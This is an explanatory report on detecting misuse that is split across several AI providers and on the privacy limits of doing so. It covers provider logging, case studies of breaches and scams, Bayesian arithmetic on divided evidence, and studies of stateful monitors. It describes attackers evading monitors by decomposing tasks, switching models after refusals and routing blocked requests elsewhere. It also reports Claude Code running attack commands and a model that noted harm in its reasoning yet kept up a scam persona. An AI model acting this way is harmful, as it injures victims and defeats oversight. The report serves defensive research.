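# Detecting misuse spread across several AI providers, and the privacy limits on doing so

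## What an AI provider can see of its customers

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, do so through a website or app, which sends their words to a model running in a company's data centre and returns the answer. A provider is a company that runs a model as a service like this and can see the requests that reach it. The provider is often also the developer, the company that trained the model, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. But a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft may also run another firm's model for its own customers.

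AI providers prohibit uses such as fraud, malware and covert propaganda, but each monitors only its own traffic for them. In cross-provider misuse, someone does part of a harmful project with one company's model and the rest with another's, so each company has a record of only part of it. Detecting this requires combining records that separate companies hold about their users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. How feasible and how intrusive that would be depends on what each provider already holds.

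### The path of one request

An AI provider's record of a customer begins at sign-up. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a name, contact details, login credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. Much of this is self-reported, but some providers now ask certain users for proof. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Anthropic has been able to require a government identity document and a selfie since July 2026.

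When the person sends a message, the browser gives OpenAI the text along with the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser type, the time of the request, the time zone and device identifiers. OpenAI uses the IP address to estimate the general area where the connection reaches the public internet, which may not be where the person is.

The provider also has to handle the prompt and any attached files, because the model processes them. A classifier runs alongside the model. This is a program that sorts text into categories of harm and assigns a score or severity level. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds in this way. If it suspects a violation, it may withhold the answer while it runs further checks, and the user receives nothing if the request fails them. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, classifies both prompts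 and outputs.

An AI provider usually keeps a copy of the answers it sends to users. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier results from API requests in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or third parties. It classes account details, billing and usage statistics separately, as "system data". Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after serving the request.

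If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. For as long as five years, then, it may know that it judged a chat to be misuse but be unable to reread the chat to check that judgment.

### How the kind of access changes the view

The person with the French email is using consumer chat, where whoever types the prompt is the provider's own customer. But a large share of use comes through an API (application programming interface), which lets a business connect its own software to the model. The people who use that software may never have heard of the provider. The provider knows the business and its billing details, and it sees the prompts unless a contract keeps them out of its logs, but it may know nothing about the person behind a prompt.

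OpenAI's partial remedy is the safety identifier, a code that the business attaches to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI advises businesses to create the code by hashing the user's username or email address, which turns it into a fixed string of characters, so that OpenAI does not receive the original. For visitors who have not logged in, the business can send a session number. The identifier is optional and does not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a business that uses several must send the same value to each.

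If a business sends no user identifiers in this optional field, OpenAI can act only against the business as a whole. Repeated high-risk requests trigger an error and a warning email. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the entire organisation loses access to GPT-5, so one abusive user can cut off every legitimate user of the same app. If the business does send identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual instead, though it warns that the block only works if the business stops that person from opening a new account. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one it flagged by mistake.

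When a business buys access through an intermediary, the developer is another step removed from the user. Some businesses use a reseller or gateway, a service that forwards requests to the models of several companies. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that can pass an opaque user code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so that a penalty falls on one user rather than on all of the customer's traffic. Other businesses use a cloud platform, where the cloud company may do the monitoring. Microsoft, for example, checks its Azure traffic for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct.

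Small differences between products can determine which company holds the log. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out where the data goes. If a customer uses such a model through Amazon Bedrock, the retained prompts stay in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic handles the retained data itself if the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, a different product on the same company's cloud. Anyone who wants to reconstruct what a person did with Claude must therefore first find out which product the person used.

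Providers can see least when people use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A person who runs one at home sends no requests to a provider, so the provider has no account or IP address to examine, and the only logs are those the user chooses to keep.

| Kind of access | Whom the provider knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | The account holder, as far as the details are true | Whether the same person holds other accounts |
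| API | The business that pays | Which end user wrote the prompt |
| Reseller or cloud | The intermediary, sometimes the business behind it | The end user; for the developer, sometimes the prompts too |
| Model run at home | Nobody | Everything |

### Activity outside the provider's view

Even in consumer chat, the provider doesn't know what users do with its answers once they leave its servers. A user who asks for a French translation might send it to a client, or might add a fraudulent link and send it to ten thousand strangers, and the request is the same in both cases.

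OpenAI's threat investigators often cannot confirm what customers do with a model's output elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to work on components of malware. The models refused the openly malicious requests but supplied code with ordinary uses, which the operator then "likely" assembled into something harmful elsewhere. The investigators inferred this from the pattern of requests and from posts in a Telegram channel used by criminal groups, where the operator had displayed evidence of the work. OpenAI had no record of the finished program in use, and the investigators write that they are "not able to independently verify any off-platform activity".

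A provider also cannot see the requests its customers send to other companies. The same investigators followed a Russian influence operation whose operators had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for a video generator. Videos matching those prompts later appeared on TikTok, but OpenAI could not confirm which company's service had made them.

A provider can fill some of these gaps with indicators, which are pieces of data that help it recognise an actor or a method it has met elsewhere. An indicator may be an email address, an IP address or a characteristic way of phrasing prompts. Some indicators are much stronger evidence than others. In one case, OpenAI found that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had also, according to outside reporting, sent phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords), a match that few innocent people would share. In another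 case, the overlap with a security firm's report on suspected North Korean hackers included the Korean language, the themes of the work, and activity that fitted two East Asian time zones. Most people in South Korea would also match the language and time zone. OpenAI declined to say who was behind the accounts, but banned them for what they were doing.

### The "gray zone"

Requests like the translated email are a problem for every provider. OpenAI writes, without giving a figure, that a "meaningful share of threat activity" falls into a "gray zone" of prompts and outputs that could indicate either innocent work or abuse, depending on their context. Its examples are translating texts, modifying code and creating a website.

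Requests like these are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The term is common in security testing, where the same code probes a company's defences whether or not the company ordered the test, and in virology, where knowing how a virus spreads helps vaccine makers and could help an attacker. In the Korean-language case, many of the requests concerned software debugging, cryptography and browser development, which are everyday work for programmers.

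Much malicious activity looks ordinary because the people behind it want the same help as millions of other customers. The actors OpenAI banned were mostly adding AI to work they already knew how to do, and they wanted fewer language errors and faster routine code. A stricter classifier does not solve this, because the text does not contain the information that distinguishes these actors from other customers.

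A low base rate, meaning that few users are malicious, makes the problem worse. If, to use invented figures, 100 users in a million are malicious and a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate users, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people, a hundred times the number of real offenders. The same imbalance can occur within a single topic. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. On that estimate, a filter that flagged any talk of scams could catch as many as three people protecting themselves for every scammer.

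### Four levels of judgment

OpenAI deals with the gray zone by looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. This means assessing more material at once, which a monitor can do at four levels. Each level requires a link that the level below it does not.

| Level | What the email translation might look like | What someone must link |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | A polite email in French | Nothing |
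| Session | The same conversation turns to imitating a bank's login page | The messages of one conversation |
| Account over time | Similar emails for weeks, each in another bank's name | Stored records and a stable identifier for the user |
| Several providers | Another company's model has built a website under one of those names | Records that different companies hold |

A provider can check a single request without any record of earlier ones, then delete it. OpenAI's safety checks for zero-retention customers have worked this way, assessing each interaction on its own. Checking a whole session is nearly as easy in an ordinary chat, because the app sends the earlier messages with each new one so that the model can follow the conversation.

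Moving up to an account over time is the most demanding step. It requires a stateful monitor, which is a detector that judges a user's requests across sessions, and either the provider or some other system has to keep the text for a while. The sessions must also be linked to the same person, and an account number is enough for that only if the person has one account. The Korean-language operators had many accounts, which were active in narrow windows of time and each used for its own kind of technical work. OpenAI treated the accounts as one cluster, and they resembled the activity in the security firm's report only when viewed together.

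OpenAI and Anthropic both now hold that their most capable models need monitoring across multiple interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are seen together, and it mentions actors who coordinate across accounts. Anthropic argues that espionage and data extortion also show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day retention rule with OpenAI's plan to have automated systems examine related interactions and pass on only a narrow warning signal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* has since announced an option for businesses to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The companies' agreement on the need for such monitoring carries some weight because they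 are competitors and disagree about storage. But each was defending a policy its customers had to accept, and neither said how many campaigns single-request checks had missed.

Each higher level of monitoring also collects more data about people who are not suspected of anything. A session check covers one conversation, while an account monitor needs weeks of everyone's prompts, because nobody can know in advance whose prompts will matter. Those prompts may contain health records or trade secrets.

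Linking one person's activity across several providers is a different problem from linking it within one company, where the records sit in systems that the company controls. Companies share no common account number, and a safety identifier that one app generates from its internal user numbers does not identify the same person in another. The link has to come from something the person happened to reuse, such as an email address, or from a resemblance in the work itself, and one company has to disclose it before the other can look. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with "industry peers" to detect or prevent fraud and other illegal activity, and it also receives information from security partners. In 2025 OpenAI connected an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before, and it credited Anthropic's public report for the match.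 By then each company had already used its own records to shut down the accounts it knew of.

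## Attacks carried out with several vendors' models

Public reports describe a few attacks and scams in which one actor used models from more than one company. Outside researchers discovered the two best-documented break-ins because the attackers had left their own files open on the internet. The files covered work done with models from two companies, and each company's logs would have contained only the work done with its own models.

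### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*, the attacker reached about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone. The Israeli cybersecurity firm Gambit Security uncovered the campaign when its researchers found the attacker's conversation logs with Claude online.

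The attacker broke in mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run commands on a computer as well as write code. TechRadar, citing Gambit, reports that Claude Code generated and executed roughly 75% of the remote commands, meaning those that run on a victim's machine from outside. The attacker used GPT-4.1 to process data from the servers. A custom 17,550-line program sent the data through OpenAI's API, which returned 2,597 structured intelligence reports.

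On this account, Anthropic received the instructions for much of the break-in, while OpenAI received stolen data and requests to analyse it. OpenAI's part would have been harder to recognise, because system administrators also use software to summarise what is on their servers. But Anthropic's part included commands against live government systems. The case is weaker evidence of a gap between providers than it first appears, because Anthropic held most of the relevant record and a better detector there might have caught the attack without OpenAI's help.

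That conclusion depends on how the work was divided, and press accounts differ. Expert Insights describes the 75% as the share of remote commands from "AI-assisted workflows", which may include models other than Claude. Other details changed between Gambit's first blog post, on 24 February 2026, and its technical report of 10 April. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports an early count of ten agencies and a financial institution, with over 1,000 prompts to Claude Code. Later coverage gives nine agencies. Live Science (2026) attributes the attack to a small group, and TechRadar to a single actor.

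Such differences are common while an investigation is under way, but all of these figures come from one firm's reading of the files it recovered. A count of prompts in those files is a minimum, since the attacker may have deleted some conversations or stored them elsewhere. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have the server-side records that could confirm the totals.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic investigated the breach and banned the accounts, and says its latest model is better at detecting misuse. The attacker already had the records by the time Anthropic banned the accounts. Security Affairs reports that the attacker used Claude for about a month, so Anthropic had about that long to notice the misuse.

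### More than 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the second break-in. Amazon's security researchers found it in much the same way as the first, by coming across a publicly accessible server that held the attacker's tools, AI-written attack plans, source code and data about the victims. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, the Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group working for money, compromised over 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. FortiGate is a brand of firewall, which controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

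The researchers concluded from these files that the actor used at least two commercial language model providers, which they do not name. The actor relied mainly on one service to develop tools and plan attacks, and turned to the other for extra planning when stuck inside a particular victim's network. In one instance, the actor submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more of it.

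If that request went to the second service, as the account suggests, the provider whose model did less of the work may have held the clearest single piece of evidence. A list of someone's live passwords, sent with a request to go further, looks suspicious even without the rest of the campaign. But a tester hired by the victim could send the same thing. The provider would have needed to find out whether the victim had agreed to it, and might not have been able to tell from the other provider's logs.

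AWS says it could see the operation because of the actor's "inadequate operational security". Amazon also provides models through its Bedrock service, but the discovery did not come from Bedrock, and AWS observed no use of its own infrastructure in the campaign. It passed indicators to partners but does not say whether those partners included the two providers, or whether either provider had already noticed the actor.

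The evidence for AI use also varies in quality. A plan that a model wrote for a specific victim is fairly direct evidence. AWS also relies on code style, such as comments that only repeat a function's name, but an inexperienced programmer could write those too. AWS does not explain how it told the providers apart.

### An operator who described the other models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published the same month, describes a case in which the evidence that other models were used came from the user's own account of the work. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish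 the text.

The investigators inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They searched the web for a hashtag that, according to the status report, the campaign had launched, and found a small number of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons under the hashtag, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Most of the posts had no engagement, and the campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit view counts.

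Further documents that the user gave ChatGPT to edit named other models. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if it is true, it does not show that these models were used in the campaign against Takaichi. The user also claimed that the province had 300 human operators, who could have written the posts themselves.

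The user described the models as running on the teams' own hardware. If so, OpenAI could not have learned the rest by asking another company. It learned about the wider operation from the user's prompts and a search of the open web. OpenAI does not explain what first drew its attention to the account, but the detail in its report depends on the user having returned just after its model refused to help and shared the operation's internal documents.

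### Logs on the attackers' own machines

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research group, published a study based on a larger collection of such material. AI programming tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a log of prompts on the computer where they run, separate from any the provider keeps. Talos says it collected a "significant corpus" of these files from malicious actors, but does not say how many it collected or how.

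In the logs, one operator of a network of hijacked devices seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and had a model write the network's software. Another actor used a model to build and maintain a bulk email system. A Chinese-speaking operator's AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two unusually long sessions, most of them commands to the computer.

The study is less informative about cross-provider misuse than its size suggests. Talos mostly refers to "AI" or "the model" without naming the vendor, so its cases cannot show how many of these people used models from several companies. In one clear example, a Spanish-speaking actor moved to an uncensored model after another model objected.

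The recovered files also lack important evidence, even though a log on an attacker's machine can be much fuller than a provider's. Talos had the instruction files, tools and tool output of a French-speaking operator who harvested passwords and keys, but no conversations. In another case, where someone secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, Talos had conversations, but none that directly connected the AI to the mining software.

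Talos was unsure whether some of the fullest logs showed a crime. Many of the actors said they were taking part in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. One workspace contained a real programme's rules and over 40 orderly findings, and Talos judged its owner to be a legitimate researcher. A Brazilian operator with 64 recorded sessions was harder to classify. The operator kept test spreadsheets and supplied a report attributed to a security company, but also had passwords tried on a server that the operator admitted did not belong to the target.

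Combining providers' records would show more of what a person did, but not necessarily whether the person was allowed to do it. Talos had whole conversations, including instructions and results, and in some cases still could not establish whether the system's owner had given permission. Permission may be recorded only in a contract between two other parties.

### Cases that providers found themselves

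Providers also find such operations without an open server. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of these operations also used other vendors' models, not counting the distillation campaigns, in which a company queries a model in bulk to train a rival model on its answers.

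The clearest division of labour between models was in a romance scam run by a China-based studio. The studio had more than 20 dating apps and told users that the people on them were real. Claude wrote the messages for about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Paid workers handled the remaining profiles, using replies suggested by a small model from another developer. That model also scored faces for attractiveness, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures.

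Each part of the operation looked ordinary on its own. The instructions to Claude read like those of a normal role-playing or companion app, and neither the deception nor the studio's way of making money was visible in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the harm was noted in the model's reasoning, but the model kept replying in character. The image company would have seen requests for portraits. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other providers. It does not explain how it first found the studio.

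In another case, in May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

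So the competitor would have received the most worrying requests without the everyday work around them. Anthropic had that everyday work and enough blocked requests to start an investigation, and it reported its findings to the affected companies and government authorities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The operator regained access within days of the bans.

In other cases, the evidence reasonably suggests that a second company's model was used but doesn't identify the company. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in batches, each with 15 prompts for an image generator. Claude could not make images, so Anthropic concluded that the prompts "were probably exported" to other companies' models. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about the Russian operation whose video prompts it found in ChatGPT.

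Two further operations combined Claude with models running on their own hardware. One, in China, was building software to plan attacks on air defences. In the other, a consultant built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform kept running on local models after Anthropic banned the consultant. A French-speaking activist's system ran on stolen API keys and compared findings from several AI models.

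In a case involving Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to its platform. Anthropic investigated and found an account that produced political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic put the campaign in the lowest category of a six-point scale of influence because it reached no real audience. The case is more useful than the larger ones as evidence that sharing between providers can work, because the tip led to an account that Anthropic had not yet acted on.

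| Case | What each company could see | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | Anthropic: much of the break-in. OpenAI: stolen data to analyse | Gambit, from conversation logs left online |
| FortiGate firewalls | One provider: tools and plans. Another: help inside a victim's network | Amazon, from the attacker's open server |
| Campaign against Takaichi | OpenAI: a refused plan and later status reports. Local models: no provider | OpenAI, largely from what the user typed |
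| Dating apps | Anthropic: conversations. Others: suggested replies and images | Anthropic, method not published |
| Biology platform | Anthropic: everyday work and blocked requests. A competitor: sensitive requests | Anthropic, after a classifier blocked a request |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic: articles and image prompts. Unknown image company: probably the prompts | Anthropic, in an internal investigation |
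| Kenyan tweets | Anthropic: batches of tweets. OpenAI: activity by a returning actor | Anthropic, after a tip from OpenAI |

### Who is missing from the known cases

Researchers learned of both break-ins, and of everything in the Talos study, from files that the people involved had failed to protect or remove. As Talos puts it, "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts." This kind of research misses attackers who secure their servers and delete their logs. The known cases are therefore biased toward careless attackers, whose misuse across providers is easier to detect.

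Providers' own discoveries correct this only in part, because a provider can see another company's role only if something in its own records points to it. In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers each divide their work between two companies, and 10 of them leave their files open. Researchers find half of those 10, so the public learns of five cross-provider cases. The companies catch 20 of the careful attackers through their own monitoring but find no mention of a second model, so those 20 are recorded as single-provider cases. Only five of the 100 attacks are then recorded as cross-provider, all by attackers who left their files open.

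The same arithmetic would work with quite different numbers, so the small number of known cases does not show whether this kind of misuse is rare or common. The cases do show that it happens and that the attackers had practical reasons for it. Some needed images that Claude could not produce, and others wanted a second opinion or a model that would not refuse. Attackers often used two companies for convenience, and may have given little thought to what each company could see.

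Skilled attackers can be careless too. AWS rates the FortiGate actor's technical ability as low to medium and notes that the actor gave up on well-defended targets, but Talos also found advanced operators among the people whose logs it recovered. Some capable groups are careful about their servers but open with a chatbot. The three Iranian influence operations in Anthropic's report used VPNs to hide where they were connecting from, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. People who are careful about both are the least likely to appear anywhere in the evidence.

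Publishers' interests narrow the sample further. Gambit and Cisco sell security services, and a frightening case is good publicity for them. Talos advises companies to bring AI agents into their own security teams, and Amazon's account of the FortiGate campaign ends with a list of its security products. These interests are no reason to think the findings are false, but they make dramatic break-ins more likely to be published than dull frauds, and they are a reason to prefer figures that a second party has confirmed.

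Model providers have a different incentive to report the attacks they stopped. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has identified, and says it disrupted every one. The Mexican intrusion isn't among them, although it took place during the period its September report covers. Providers' reports alone would give too favourable an impression of their monitoring, while the cases from exposed servers are mostly attacks that had already succeeded.

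Testing a scheme for sharing information between companies on the known cases could overstate how well it works. In those cases, someone had already found a link between the companies, such as an open server or a prompt that mentioned another model. A scheme that looks for such links would do well on these cases but could still miss an attacker who leaves none.

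## How splitting a task weakens the evidence at each provider

A provider that sees half of a harmful project has far less than half the evidence against the person behind it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the loss can be.

### Ten ordinary requests

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, the odds that a randomly chosen user is malicious are 1 to 99,999. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence from a malicious user divided by the probability of seeing it from an innocent one:

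*odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

In an invented example, a harmful project takes ten steps, and each step is a request that a malicious user is three times as likely to make as an innocent one. A single request raises the probability that the user is malicious only from 0.001% to 0.003%. If one provider sees all ten requests, the odds are multiplied by 3 ten times, or by 59,049. That makes them 59,049 to 99,999, a probability of about 37%. If a provider sees only five, the odds are multiplied by 243, and the probability is about 0.24%.

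Counting users gives the same result. Suppose one malicious user among 100,000 makes all ten requests, and a third of innocent users make each request. About 410 innocent users would make the first five requests, but fewer than two would make all ten. An investigator who sees all ten requests would therefore have two or three accounts to examine, while one who sees only the first five would have more than 400.

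| Steps the provider sees | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 16% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.027% |

The loss is steep because the ratios multiply. A provider that misses half of the steps keeps only the square root of the full multiplier. If three companies each saw three or four of the ten steps, none would get a probability above 0.1%. An uneven split weakens the main provider's evidence much less, so the Mexican break-in, where Anthropic held most of the relevant record, is a milder case than an even division would have been.

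### When the requests are related

This multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent within each group, meaning that making one request doesn't change the chance of making another among either innocent or malicious users. This assumption often fails because ordinary jobs also consist of related tasks. A security tester who scans a network will probably go on to check its passwords and write up the findings, so once the provider has seen the first request, the later ones add little evidence of misuse.

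Suppose the first request still has a ratio of 3, but each later one has only 1.5. All ten together multiply the odds by about 115, and the true probability is about 0.12%. A provider that wrongly treated the steps as independent would estimate 37%, roughly 300 times too high. Splitting the history still weakens the evidence, since five steps now give a probability of 0.015%, but even the full history is unconvincing.

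The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when requests are common separately but rare together. Suppose one innocent user in ten makes each of two requests, only one in 10,000 makes both, and malicious users always make both. Each request alone multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 10. A provider that sees both requests and treats them as independent would multiply the odds by 100, but the correct multiplier is 10,000. Most of the evidence is in the combination, which a provider that receives only one of the requests cannot see. This is the main difficulty in detecting decomposition, in which someone divides a harmful project into steps that each look harmless.

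### Exchanging scores without prompts

If the steps are independent and two providers know they have the same user, they can recover the full result without sharing any prompts. Each calculates the multiplier for its own five steps, 243, and sends it to the other. Since 243 × 243 is 59,049, both arrive at 37%.

The companies would need to exchange these multipliers rather than their final probabilities, because each company's 0.24% already takes into account how rare malicious users are. If they averaged their two results, they would get 0.24% again, even though together they have twice the evidence. They should apply the base rate only once, after combining their multipliers.

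A score must also mean the same thing at both companies. If one company's classifier gives each step a ratio of 4 when the correct figure is 3, its five steps produce a multiplier of 1,024, and the combined estimate rises from 37% to 71%. There is no reason to expect matching scores from companies with different models and customers. To check their scores, the companies would need confirmed examples of misuse as well as records of innocent use.

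Related requests cause errors that checking each provider's scores separately would not remove. In the security-testing example, each provider would treat the first request it saw as the start of the job and give it the full ratio of 3, so their combined multiplier would be about 231, twice the correct figure. For the two requests that are rare together, the exchanged scores would give a multiplier of 100, a hundredth of the correct figure. A provider receiving a score doesn't know which requests it came from, so it can't tell whether they repeat its own evidence or complete it. Exchanging scores therefore works best when each step is slightly suspicious on its own, and it may fail against a carefully divided task.

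### Experiments on stateful monitors

Researchers have tested how much a monitor gains from seeing more of a user's history, but only with simulated traffic to a single provider. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, June 2025) introduced 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models consistently refuse and weak models get wrong. Simulated attackers sought the answers through requests that looked harmless. For comparison, simulated innocent users made requests derived from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge whose questions leading models do answer.

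Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 when it judged the divided requests one at a time. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.76.

The stateful version kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from histories of 10 to 400 prompts, and judged them together. This raised the trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. A longer history apparently helps more when the model is good at connecting the requests.

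These results are hard to apply in practice because the benchmark gives curves rather than a detection rate at a chosen false-positive rate. False positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. The innocent requests were also unusual, since they all came from a test about hazardous subjects. Everyday traffic would contain fewer requests on these subjects, but also many kinds of work that the benchmark never tested.

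Isak and Dressman's *Magnet* (August 2026) instead records what a user has obtained. After each session, a language model compares the assistant's answers with an expert-written list of capabilities, such as a web form that captures passwords, and marks those the answers supplied. The marks accumulate under one user ID. Magnet flags the user when the marked capabilities cover a set share of what any attack on the list requires.

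The test used 336 scenarios. The attacks involved phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon, while the innocent scenarios combined real ChatGPT conversations with failed attack attempts. Two other detectors used the same underlying model. One judged each session separately, and the other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and judged them together.

| Detector | Attacks caught (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) | F1, a combined score |
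|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95%, calculated from the other figures | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using the history at all. Magnet beat the second detector by three percentage points, or at most ten scenarios, which is weak evidence that its list of capabilities is the better design. The list also limits Magnet to attacks whose parts an expert has described in advance.

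Isak and Dressman do not state a false-positive rate. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's precision and recall imply a rate of roughly 3.6%. An attacker would then be about 21 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent user. Where one user in 100,000 is malicious, a flagged user would still have only about a 0.02% chance of being malicious, so the 95% precision depends on how common attacks were in the test.

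F1 has the same weakness, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead reports how many attacks a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of innocent transcripts. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks, but each transcript was a single conversation, largely written by a language model. All the monitors were also poor at raising the alarm at the right moment in a divided task, between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

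*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which works across accounts without first establishing that they belong to one person. It groups similar work from different accounts, and a language model reviews a group once enough weak signals have accumulated. The researchers tested it on simulated cyberattacks mixed with innocent conversations, mostly about coding, and compared it with an ordinary monitor that judged each conversation separately.

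With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, depending on its settings, and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. To catch 85% of campaigns at this ratio, the stateful monitor had to disrupt 4.3% of innocent conversations and the ordinary one 9.01%.

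The cross-account view helped, but Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, and real traffic probably contains far less misuse than one conversation in a hundred. The detection rate counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests, while the false-positive rate applies to each conversation. An innocent person who has many conversations would therefore have many chances of being wrongly refused.

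### What carries over to two companies

None of these experiments divided one user's history between companies, and apparently no published study has. Isak and Dressman leave multiple accounts and multiple model families to future work. In the 2025 benchmark, the simulated attackers used a second, weaker model that the monitor could not see, but the monitor received every request to the main model under one account.

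The closest measurement is of a single service that cannot link related accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten monitoring policies on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. No policy reliably stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of these innocent requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

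Better understanding of the requests did not solve the problem. One policy was given the exact function each request supplied, which no real provider would have. Counting requests across the whole service, it stopped every attack, but only by refusing more than 22% of the matched innocent requests. It stopped no attacks when it kept a separate count for each group of requests that the service could link. A reference policy that was given the identity of whoever was collecting the answers stopped every attack without refusing any innocent request.

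Sun and colleagues also prove that a service cannot determine from its own records whether one person is combining the answers or several unrelated people are using them separately, because the requests can be identical in both cases. When they are, their likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so examining more of them does not change the odds.

This simulated service had all the requests in one place. A company that holds only part of a history has less evidence, so the same limit applies to that company. The measured failure rates transfer less well to real cases, because the researchers selected tasks in which every request would pass inspection by itself, while the attackers in the known cases were often much less careful.

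*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) also tests sharing between separate logs, although Microsoft owns them all. Microsoft runs several AI services that are not allowed to show one another their users' prompts. In the paper's system, a service that flags a suspicious prompt removes personal details and converts the rest into a string of ones and zeros that represents its meaning. It then flips some of these at random to make the original harder to reconstruct. Other services can search their own logs for similar strings. The system had an F1 score of 0.94 at matching related attack prompts, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older method of fingerprinting text. But one service has to flag a prompt before there is anything to share, which may never happen if every step looks ordinary.

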